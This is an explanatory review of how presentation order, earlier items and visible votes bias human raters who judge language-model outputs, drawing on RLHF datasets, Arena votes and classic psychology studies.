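# Order effects and herding when human raters judge model outputs in sequence

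## How do people judge model outputs, and where can order enter?

Developers of chatbots and other language models rely on people, known as raters, to judge which outputs are good. Raters may be paid contractors or volunteers voting on a website. Their verdicts help train new models and rank existing ones. An order effect is a change in a verdict caused by where or when an output appeared, rather than by its content. Herding is the tendency of raters to move their verdicts towards those they can see from other people. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers studied both long before language models existed, so much of the evidence comes from outside AI.

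Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of chatbot answers in an afternoon. Each screen shows a user's question with one answer on the left and one on the right, and the rater clicks the better answer or declares a tie. On 30 of the screens, a note gives the verdict of a colleague who has already judged that pair. The resulting data contains each prompt, its two answers and the result. An analyst can't tell from this data whether a result would have been different if the answers had been swapped, the pair had come earlier in the afternoon, or the rater hadn't seen a colleague's verdict.

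### Formats and destinations

Pairwise comparison, in which a rater compares two outputs, is the most common format. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several versions. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale does not allow ties. Developers often keep only the winner and loser for training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

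A rater can also rank several outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. For the training data, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers produces K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. These comparisons are not independent, because one person produced them all in one sitting, and misplacing a single answer can make up to eight of them wrong. According to the 2025 edition of Lambert's book, the pairs are so closely related that a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset. OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training for this reason.

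In the remaining format, raters score one output at a time, with a thumbs up or down, a 1–5 rating or a 0–100 slider. These scores are often converted into comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists score AI-generated hypotheses, then created a pair wherever a scientist had scored one hypothesis above another. If what a rater had just read lowered a score by a point, that could change which hypothesis ranked higher in a pair the rater never directly compared.

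Researchers disagree about whether comparisons or scores are better. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) favors comparisons, arguing that they are simpler and more likely to produce agreement between raters because someone scoring a single text has to measure it against an imagined baseline. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that comparisons tend to reward assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and that scores preserve finer differences of opinion. The choice of format probably also affects which order effects matter most. In a comparison, raters can judge the answers against each other, but one answer has to appear first or on the left. When raters score a single answer, they have no other answer on the screen and may use the last one they saw as a baseline.

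The verdicts have three main uses. Many are used to train a reward model, which learns to predict which output people would prefer and then supplies the training signal for another model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Other verdicts serve as internal tests. Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors compare each model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline, and score outputs from 1 to 7. The rest go to public leaderboards, of which Arena is the best known. According to its *FAQ*, visitors vote between two anonymous models and learn the names only afterwards, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies.

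### From verdicts to scores

Reward models and leaderboards commonly share the same piece of mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor i a single strength score, u_i, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The competitors are individual answers to a prompt in a reward model, and the models themselves on a leaderboard.

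Leaderboards usually rescale scores to resemble chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the Arena leaderboard, the first model scored 1124 and the tenth 1061, based on votes released in July 2025. That 63-point gap means odds of 10^(63/400), or about 1.44 to 1, so the leader's predicted win rate against the tenth-placed model is 59% of decided votes. Against the second-placed model, 26 points behind, it is 54%. If a quirk of presentation consistently shifted four votes in a hundred to one of two evenly matched models, it would produce a gap as large as the one between first and second place.

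The basic Bradley–Terry model has no term for order effects. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that analysts often assume outcomes are independent once they know which competitors met. Statisticians can add an order term, much as they do for home advantage in sport, but they need to know which output came first.

### Three routes for order

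The order in which answers appear on the screen can affect which one a rater picks. If the same answer wins more often on the left than on the right, that is a position effect. It arises entirely within one comparison, so an experimenter can test for it by swapping the sides.

A rating can also depend on what the rater judged earlier. After several bad answers, a mediocre one may look good, which psychologists call contrast. Or a rater who has just given a 6 may lean towards giving another 6, which they call assimilation. To detect either of these sequence effects, an analyst needs to know what the rater saw and when, but that information is usually missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets typically contain prompts, answers and labels, often include timestamps, and only sometimes identify raters. They rarely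 record earlier items, breaks or time on task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose, as a hypothesis to test, that hours of distressing material gradually change what raters reward.

Finally, a colleague's verdict, seen in a note before judging, can act as an anchor that draws the rater's own judgment towards it. When many raters respond this way, the result is herding. Copying is sometimes the sensible choice, and a run of raters who all copy is called an information cascade. Opinions can also spread without a note. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that OpenAI's InstructGPT raters could take edge cases to the researchers in a shared chat room, and that an early Anthropic project kept a Slack channel for hard cases. Neither arrangement is the same as displaying votes, but each lets one person's opinion reach many raters at once.

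### Independent and shared errors

The usual remedy for unreliable judgments is to collect more of them, which works well as long as the errors are unrelated. Suppose 15 raters score the same answer, and each score is off by a random amount with variance s². Some scores are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel when averaged, and the variance of the average is s²/15.

If the errors tend to go the same way, less cancels. With N raters and a correlation of ρ between any two raters' errors, the variance of the average becomes s²(1+(N−1)ρ)/N. One can then ask how many fully independent raters would do equally well:

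effective number of raters = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For 15 raters and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 15/3.8, or about 4. Adding more raters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. A thousand raters with the same correlation are equivalent to slightly fewer than 5 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply a formula from survey sampling to a workforce of 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 who share an employer and working conditions. If the correlation within each cluster were 0.1, the 1,000 raters would provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

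The nearest measurements come from a different task, labeling how pairs of sentences relate to each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave this task to nine language models and found a mean error correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. For panels of ten humans, Kohli estimates the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The human labels were drawn at random from a pool of 100 per item, so these correlations reflect that many people get the same items wrong. They cannot show whether raters influenced one another.

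A bias that always pushes the same way is worse than correlation, because it makes an average wrong rather than just less precise, and collecting more labels won't reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if a fraction f of the labels come from conditions that raise an answer's chance of winning by δ, the overall win rate rises by f × δ. With a fifth of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even contest becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits those labels exactly will score two equally good answers about 0.12 apart.

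How the developer collects the data largely determines whether an order effect averages out across raters or biases them in the same direction. If all 15 raters see answer A on the left, the order favors the same answer for all of them, but if a coin flip decides the sides separately for each rater, the biases mostly cancel. The same is true of showing items in a fixed order or shuffling them for each rater. Letting raters see earlier verdicts is a bigger problem because this itself makes their votes correlated. If the first rater makes a mistake and others follow it, 12 matching votes out of 15 look like strong evidence but add little to the first vote.

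### When there may be no settled preference

So far, this account has assumed that the rater has a view of the two answers which order then disturbs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question that assumption. Drawing on sixty years of survey research and psychology, they argue that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often assemble a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They sort annotation responses into four kinds:

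- non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it;
- constructed preferences, which the rater forms during the task and which vary with context;
- measurement artifacts, such as a misread question;
- genuine preferences, which stay reasonably stable across time and wording.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases were already known to be inconsistent, so they give little indication of how common non-attitudes are overall. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were. Among pairs of scores for prompts that made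 the same request in different words, 17% differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters also tended to see more harm, but that doesn't necessarily make them right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent almost automatically, and the authors leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

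Both datasets contain scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. In many comparisons, however, neither answer is clearly better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building reward models, describes pairs for which even trained annotators struggled to say confidently which answer was better.

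An experiment on comparisons found something similar. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the substitute in detail. Poor memory may explain some of this, because the page showed only one answer and participants could not compare it with the other. Some justifications also drew on the answer the person had originally picked. The result suggests that many choices were weakly held, but it does not show that they were arbitrary.

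Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts arguably has a weak preference that a model can learn from. Ghafouri and colleagues agree in part, but they want to separate such cases from those where no preference exists and those where the answer depends on something a model should not learn, such as presentation order. They include order consistency among their proposed tests.

A judgment can only be distorted relative to some standard. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's verdict can play, and each implies a different standard. When raters extend the developer's own judgment, as in the InstructGPT project, a verdict is distorted if the researchers would not have given it. When raters supply evidence, a verdict is distorted if it misreports a fact or the views of a community. When raters have the authority to decide, there is no outside answer to compare their verdict with, so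 a critic can only object to how they reached it.

A verdict depends on order if arranging the same material differently would have changed it. An experimenter can test this across many raters without knowing what any of them prefers. Finding a rater's underlying preference is harder. Judging the pair in both orders may help to recover it if the rater consistently favors one answer. A rater who has no preference and always clicks on the left will pick each answer once, which should be recorded as a tie.

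## Does it matter which of two answers is shown first?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, where they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they reported that people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have affected their choice.

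The sample was small, and choosing stockings from a row of four is very different from comparing two chatbot answers. Nisbett and Wilson could only guess that shoppers, used to looking around before they buy, held off on the pairs they saw first. Still, because the stockings were identical, quality could not explain the result. Shoppers also denied that position had influenced them, which suggests that a developer who wants to know whether position sways its raters will learn little by asking them.

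### Why position might change a verdict

Because reading takes effort, a rater may read one answer, find it good enough and click without properly reading the other. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. It favors the answer shown first, more so when that answer is often acceptable and the other is easy to skip.

Even raters who read both answers may treat them differently. They have nothing to compare the first answer to, so it can become the standard for the second, and they then notice mainly what is new in the second. A helpful extra example makes the second answer look better and an extra mistake makes it look worse, so this effect can favor either answer.

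Memory gives the second answer an advantage because the rater has read it more recently. This advantage should matter most when going back to the first answer is difficult.

Finally, a rater may see no difference between the two answers but still have to pick one, and then does so by habit or convenience. Ghafouri and colleagues would call such a response a non-attitude. These default choices should become more common as answers become harder to tell apart, and less common if the rater can declare a tie.

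The predictions differ by format:

| Mechanism | Side-by-side text | Stacked code | Audio heard in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first acceptable answer | Favors the left, among people who read left to right | Favors the top, especially if one keystroke accepts it | Favors the first clip, unless listeners must play both |
| Using the first answer as the standard | Either direction, but weak, because raters can look back and forth | Either direction, but weak for snippets that fit on one screen | Either direction, and stronger, because listeners compare the second clip with a memory |
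| Better memory of the last answer | Slightly favors the right when answers are long | Little effect | Favors the second clip |
| Default choice between equals | Favors a habitual side | Favors the easier key | Favors the handier button |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once and partly cancel out. An overall effect near zero could mean that position has no influence, or that some raters favor the first answer because they stop early while others favor the second because they remember it best.

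### Copilot Arena: 86% for the top slot

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows programmers two AI-written completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the extension counts either choice as a vote. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing. The extension assigns the models to top and bottom at random and waits for both completions before displaying either, so the faster model's completion doesn't appear first.

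Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The median vote came 7 seconds after the two completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues took as a sign that users had considered both.

Their appendix makes that harder to believe. Users picked the top completion 86% of the time, and the bottom one got only about 1,600 votes. Because the order was random, the top completions were no better on average, so nearly all of the imbalance must come from position.

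Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, and the researchers concluded that choosing the top one was not automatic. But 6 seconds is also long enough to read a short completion, decide it is acceptable and press Tab without reading the other one.

A second check also suggests that users who chose the top completion were not comparing it with the bottom one. Chi and colleagues measured how similar the two completions were in each pair. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer to decide when the two were more alike, as one would expect of people comparing them. Similarity made no such difference among users who chose the top one.

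The design cannot distinguish stopping early from choosing by default, because the top completion always has the easier key, Tab, which many programmers also use to accept suggestions in other tools. Swapping the two keys while leaving the completions in place would help separate these explanations.

Accepting code also differs from judging it, because a programmer in the middle of a task has no particular reason to find the better of two usable completions. The 86% figure is good evidence about votes people cast as a by-product of their work, but it probably overstates the effect of order on raters whose job is to compare.

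### Keeping only the votes for the bottom completion

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, reused Copilot Arena's votes to test how well AI judges predict programmers' preferences. They kept only the votes where the user accepted the bottom completion, because people who took the top one might have barely compared the two or never looked at the alternative. Someone who presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom completion has almost certainly looked past the first.

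The remaining votes seem to reflect something other people can see. On a set of 30 examples, the majority verdict of human annotators matched the original user's choice 83% of the time. In other datasets, the figures were 70% for chat answers about code and 67% for code edits. But 30 examples is very few, and without the same figure for top votes, there is no way to tell whether the filter improved agreement.

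Whether the filtered votes compare models fairly depends on why people choose the top completion. Suppose some users take it without looking at the other, and everyone else compares the two fairly. If the completions were equally good, 72% of votes would have to come from users who didn't look for the top one to get 86%. Every vote for the bottom completion would then come from a fair comparison, so a model that wins 60% of fair comparisons against a rival would also win 60% of the votes that survive the filter.

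Suppose instead that every user compares the completions but has the same bias towards the top one. A bottom completion then wins only when the user prefers it by enough to outweigh that bias, so the surviving votes exaggerate differences in quality. The model that should get 60% would get about 67%.

Inattentive users explain the timing data better than a steady pull does, although both may be present. Either way, the filter discards about six in seven votes, and those it keeps may come disproportionately from cases where the top completion was visibly bad.

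### Adding an order term

The steady pull has a standard mathematical form. Statisticians add a constant, δ, to the difference in strength between the two competitors. If i appears first, then:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j + δ))

A positive δ favors the first answer and a negative δ favors the second. When the two answers are equally strong, u_i and u_j cancel and only the order term is left. With δ = 0.4, the first answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 0.599, so it gets about 60% of the votes. If the answers swap places, it gets about 40%.

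An order term of 0.4 would also let an answer 0.4 weaker win half the time when it appears on the favored side. That is about 70 points on the chess-style rating scale that leaderboards use, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place in LMArena's sample ranking. Assigning sides at random evens this out between models but doesn't remove it from individual votes. Copilot Arena's 86% corresponds to an order term of about 1.8.

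The same δ moves fewer votes when one answer is clearly better. With a strength gap of 2, the better answer wins 92% of votes when it is on the favored side and 83% when it is on the other, a difference of about 9 percentage points, compared with 20 points between equal answers. The model therefore predicts a larger percentage effect among close answers even if δ is the same for every comparison.

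Many raters can also declare a tie. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, used a version of the model that allows for this. It writes each strength as v = e^u and adds a number ν (the Greek letter nu) for how readily raters call ties. If A appears first, the three outcomes have these weights:

- A wins: v_A · e^δ
- B wins: v_B
- Tie: ν · √(v_A · v_B · e^δ)

Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. For two equal answers with δ = 0.4 and ν = 1, A wins 40% of the time, B wins 27% and they tie 33%. A still wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties.

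### What careful readers did

Ai and colleagues wanted to know where chatbots should put advertisements. Each pair contained two versions of the same answer, with an ad for the same product in different places. The raters, who were students and researchers at universities, saw Version A on the left and Version B on the right, in random order. They answered six questions about each pair, including which version they preferred overall, and could always choose a tie. They made 1,548 comparisons with the ad marked as sponsored and 1,548 without the label.

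For overall preference, the order term was +0.070 with the label and +0.056 without it. Between two equally good versions, that would give the left one 51.7% and 51.4% of decided votes, respectively. With this many comparisons, the margin of error is at least about 0.1 in either direction, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, but the data also fit a left-hand share of around 54%.

The twelve estimates, for six questions with and without the label, ranged from −0.062 to +0.086. Ten favored the left. This could hint at a small bias toward the left, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests because the same people answered all six questions about the same pairs.

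There is little sign that the near-zero average hides some raters who always click left and others who always click right. The left version won 50.8% of decided judgments with the label and 50.9% without it, and individual raters typically differed from the average by 5 or 6 percentage points. Chance could easily produce differences that large, since the typical rater judged about 49 pairs. The AI judges in the same study showed much larger order effects, with order terms for overall preference as extreme as about −0.9.

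An attention check probably kept the human effect small. Raters also had to identify which version placed the ad earlier, and the researchers replaced responses that got this wrong. The check is hard to pass without looking at both versions, so raters had little opportunity to stop after the first. The result suggests that order matters little for careful readers who can choose a tie, but it is much weaker evidence about volunteers who vote quickly.

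### Paid annotation, and the missing estimates

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of human preferences for training reward models, reports a small effect in the opposite direction. Annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. Ignoring ties, that is roughly 52.5% to 47.5%, or an order term of about −0.1.

The paper offers two explanations. The later response may have made a stronger impression, as the memory mechanism predicts, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case some or all of the gap reflects quality. Unless models were assigned evenly to the two positions, we can't tell from the overall share which explanation is right. Adding an order term could help if the analyst knew which model wrote each response, since the model strengths would then account for the difference in quality.

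Random assignment solves this problem for the average rater. Researchers can measure how position affects an individual by showing that person each pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such a test with human annotators. For each of 25 instructions, the researchers drew 15 pairs of model outputs and added the same 15 pairs with the two outputs in reverse order. They calculated each annotator's bias as a share of the 15 pairs.

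In a swap test, inconsistency alone can look like a position effect. A rater who chooses at random will pick the same side both times for about half of the pairs. A real position effect shows up as an imbalance between pairs where the rater chose left both times and pairs where the rater chose right both times. The rater may also remember a pair and repeat the earlier verdict to appear consistent, which would hide an effect.

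There is little evidence on whether order affects chatbot votes, despite the large number cast. Arena randomizes which model appears on which side but does not appear to have published an estimate of how often the model on the left wins. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, but their main statistical model has no term for order.

The paper did include a term for answer position when analyzing MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers and experts compared answers from six models, and when analyzing a collection of 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, most of them summaries of Reddit posts. In both cases the term was meant to keep position from distorting other estimates, and the paper does not report its value.

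Memory should matter most when raters compare voice or music clips, since they cannot hear two at once. There seems to be no estimate of the order effect for AI-generated speech or music. Psychologists have known since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century that the order of two sensations, such as two lifted weights, can change how people compare them. They call this the time-order error. Its direction varies with the stimulus and the delay between the two, so it is not a safe basis for predicting the order effect in AI music.

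### Does the effect grow when answers are close?

The default-choice mechanism predicts that the order of two answers should matter. The stocking study fits this prediction, since people had no real difference to go on and position had a large effect. *LLMAdBench* fits less well, because its paired answers were also nearly identical but the order term was close to zero. Its raters had a visible difference to look for and could choose a tie, so they had less need for a default.

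Copilot Arena's timing data concern how similar the two completions are, but Chi and colleagues do not report whether raters chose the top completion more often when the two were more alike. A direct test would estimate the position effect δ separately for close and distant pairs. Comparing vote percentages isn't enough, because even a constant δ changes more votes when the answers are close.

Arena's votes allow an indirect test of whether voters often pick a side by default when two answers seem equal. If they did, random placement would turn those votes into coin flips between the models, and results between similar models would be closer to 50–50 than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues instead found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, measured on the scale of strength differences. For example, Llama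 3 70B won 64.7% of its decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

Voters also declared ties more often between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). Many people who saw no difference therefore seem to have used the tie button instead of picking a favorite side. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar quality, but the pattern also holds for unrelated models with close scores. In the closest fifth of those pairs, head-to-head results were about 8% more decisive than results against shared opponents implied.

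This evidence rules out only a large effect. When sides are assigned at random, an order term of 1.8 that applied only to close pairs would cut the apparent strength differences within those pairs roughly in half, which Bakshi and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed. An order term of 0.4 would shrink them by about 4%, which other influences could easily hide. Models with similar scores can also give very different answers to a particular prompt, so the gap between two models' scores is a poor measure of how close their answers are.

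Two existing datasets contain better data on the position effect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores. An analyst could check whether the second response's advantage is larger in those pairs than in the rest. MultiPref allows a cleaner test because it includes comparisons between two answers from the same model, about 500 for each of six models. If the order within these pairs is random, neither position has an advantage in quality, and the first answer's share of decided votes directly estimates the position effect.

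## Does a score depend on the items the rater judged before?

Swapping two answers shows whether their position changed the verdict in that comparison, but not how the items a rater saw earlier affect later judgments. Suppose a rater scores a series of chatbot answers from 1 to 10. Raters who each saw only one answer would give the first two an 8 and the third a 5.

Under assimilation, the next score moves towards the 8 the rater has just given, so the third answer might get a 6. Under contrast, the third answer looks worse because it follows a good one, and it might get a 4. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens out over a short run, for example that a coin is due to land tails after three heads. A rater who thinks this way expects a weak answer after two strong ones, and that expectation might also lead them to give the third a 4.

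Contrast and the gambler's fallacy predict the same score here, but contrast depends on how good the earlier answers were, while the fallacy depends on the verdicts the rater gave. Suppose the first two answers read well but exceeded a length limit, and the guidelines obliged the rater to give each a 3. The predictions for the third answer, which still deserves a 5, would then differ:

| First two answers | Assimilation | Contrast | Gambler's fallacy |
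|---|---|---|---|
| Read well, scored 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Read well, scored 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Verdicts and quality usually go together, so real data rarely separate the explanations this neatly.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The best evidence for the gambler's fallacy comes from professionals making yes-or-no decisions outside AI. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, used a lag regression, which predicts each decision from the one before it:

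current decision = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls + error

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so β₁ is the change in the chance of a yes when the previous decision was a yes rather than a no. If cases arrive in random order and judges decide each one only on its merits, β₁ should be zero. The controls matter because some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge's approvals mostly follow other approvals, so pooling lenient and harsh judges without them would produce a positive β₁ even if no judge's decisions depended on the previous case.

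Chen and colleagues first studied US asylum judges. Courts assign cases to these judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival. Across 150,357 decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The difference rose to 3.3 points when the analysis excluded judges who nearly always decided one way and included only consecutive cases of the same type on the same day. In this narrower sample, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials.

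In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed real past applications in random order. When their pay did not reward accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before. The drop was 23 points among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions. Paying for accuracy cut the drop for these officers to about 5 points.

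The third group, baseball umpires, call a pitch a strike or a ball depending on where it crosses the plate, and cameras record the true location. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. When three calls came in a row without a swing in between, umpires were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call the third pitch a strike after two strikes than after two balls. The effect was 10 to 15 times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones.

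To estimate how many decisions the sequence changed, Chen and colleagues multiplied the size of β₁ by 2a(1−a), where a is the overall share of yes decisions. For someone who says yes half the time, this halves the coefficient, so an effect of 3.3 points would change about 1.7% of decisions. They estimated 1.6% for the asylum cases with the 3.3-point effect and 9% for the loan officers with the 23-point effect.

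Most sessions in the loan experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. But the officers were not told about the balance, and the effect was smallest among those whose pay depended on accuracy, who had the most to gain from noticing it.

Contrast is harder to rule out. Among judges and loan officers, the previous decision predicted the next one, but finer measures of the previous case's quality did not help predict the next decision once the regression included the previous one. This favors the gambler's fallacy over contrast, but those measures may have been too crude to detect contrast, so Chen and colleagues still consider it a possible explanation.

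A rater comparing chatbot answers also makes a series of two-way choices, left or right. If the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, 100 pairs have about an 80% chance of containing a run of six or more in which it stays on the same side. A rater who has clicked left five times may start to expect the next better answer to be on the right. If raters behave like the umpires, this expectation would matter most when the two answers are close in quality. Developers could check their own logs for this bias, since the test needs only the sequence of choices and which answer was on which side.

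### Crowdworkers: opposite signs in different tasks

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, ran lag regressions on labels that paid online workers had given to text. Only one of their four datasets involved machine output, and its translations came from systems that predate modern language models. Their regression adds a reference score for the item:

current score = β₀ + β₁ × worker's previous score + β₂ × reference score + noise

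In three of the datasets, the reference score was an expert's judgment. For translations, it was the average score from at least 15 workers who had passed quality checks. A positive β₁ means a worker's score moves towards the previous one, and a negative β₁ means it moves away.

| Task | What workers judged | Items per batch | β₁ for careful workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | Whether one text follows from another | 20 | −0.169 |
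| Event ordering | Which of two events came first | 10 | −0.567 |
| Emotion in headlines | Strength of six emotions, and how positive or negative the headline was | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Machine translation | How much of the meaning a translation kept, on a 100-point slider | 100 | 0.030 |

The definition of "careful" differs by task. In the two yes-or-no tasks, raters counted as careful if they agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time. In the headlines task, their scores had to correlate above 0.5 with the experts' scores. In the translation task, they had to tell good translations from deliberately damaged copies and score repeated items consistently.

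The coefficients are also on different scales. Those for the yes-or-no tasks are in log-odds, the same scale as differences in Bradley–Terry strength. If a rater has a 50% chance of giving an item one label after giving the previous item the opposite label, a coefficient of −0.169 lowers that chance to 46% when the previous item got the same label, and −0.567 lowers it to 36%. For translations, a previous score one standard deviation higher raises the next score by only 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the increase was 0.192.

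Mathur and colleagues attribute the negative signs to contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and the positive one to workers using their last score as an anchor. The format may explain part of the difference. Someone choosing between two labels may expect them to balance out. Someone moving a slider has no natural scale and may start from the last position they chose. But the tasks also differed in content, difficulty and batch length, so we can't tell from this comparison whether format was the cause.

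The null result for headlines has at least two possible explanations. Each headline received seven ratings, so six other ratings separated one anger rating from the next. Each emotion also had only 1,000 ratings, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

### Why averaging 15 workers did not remove the effect

Mathur and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, which gave a larger figure than the coefficient of 0.030. That coefficient alone suggests that the problem is negligible. They grouped translations by whether the previous one had received a low, middling or high score. Those that followed a high score averaged 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low score. Averaging five workers' scores per translation reduced the gap to 0.14, and averaging 15 reduced it to 0.12.

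Averaging removed so little of the gap because everyone assigned a given batch saw it in the same order. When a translation followed a good one, all 15 workers had just seen the good one, which pushed most of their scores in the same direction.

The two results seem inconsistent. The top and bottom thirds of a set of scores typically lie about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.030 would produce a gap of less than 0.07. One reason for the discrepancy is that the reference score is biased. It averages scores from workers who all saw the translations in the same order, so the previous translation influences it too, and the regression attributes part of the effect to the current translation's quality. If half of the variation in scores were common to all workers, the true coefficient would be about 0.06 and the gap about 0.13.

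The gap may also be partly due to chance. It is a difference between raw averages, with no adjustment for translation quality, and there were only 12 batches, each with one fixed order. Good translations could have happened to follow other good ones slightly more often than expected. Because no batch had a second order, the data cannot fully separate this from a real sequence effect.

Mathur and colleagues write that a gap of this size could change how translation systems rank, and that someone could inflate a system's score by always placing its output after good translations. But they doubt that the effect changed the rankings from this dataset much. The systems appeared in random order within each batch, so over many sentences each one followed good and bad translations about equally often. The scores of individual translations are still biased, which matters more to people who use them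 to study errors or train an automatic metric. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn this shared bias into random noise.

### Two effects that can hide each other

A lag regression on the previous score gives a single coefficient, which can combine the effects of assimilation and contrast. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) separates the two using a psychology experiment in which 25 women rated the attractiveness of 80 male faces, twice each, from 1 to 8. Another 26 people had already rated the faces, providing a measure of each face's attractiveness that didn't depend on the order in the main experiment. The researchers included both the previous rating and this measure of the previous face's attractiveness in the regression.

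A previous rating one point higher raised the next rating by 0.21 points, while a previous face one point more attractive lowered it by 0.23. The first effect, assimilation, appeared in 24 of the 25 participants, and the second, contrast, appeared in all of them. On a standardized scale, which adjusts for ratings varying more than the faces' average attractiveness, the coefficients were 0.21 and −0.11.

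These effects nearly cancel. A face one point more attractive was itself rated about 1.09 points higher, which raised the next rating by 0.21 × 1.09, or 0.23, and offset the contrast almost exactly. Comparing only the ratings after attractive faces with those after unattractive ones would have shown almost no difference. A regression on the previous rating alone would have given a standardized coefficient of about 0.16, understating the assimilation by a quarter. The translation coefficient may mask some contrast in the same way.

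Further experiments suggest that the two effects have different causes. When participants gave their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key, assimilation weakened, so some of it probably came from repeating the same movement. When faces alternated with ringtones, ratings still shifted towards the previous rating, but contrast with the previous item disappeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that contrast arises in perception and assimilation from anchoring on the last rating. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a rater who goes from a poem to a tax question might show little contrast but still give both answers similar scores.

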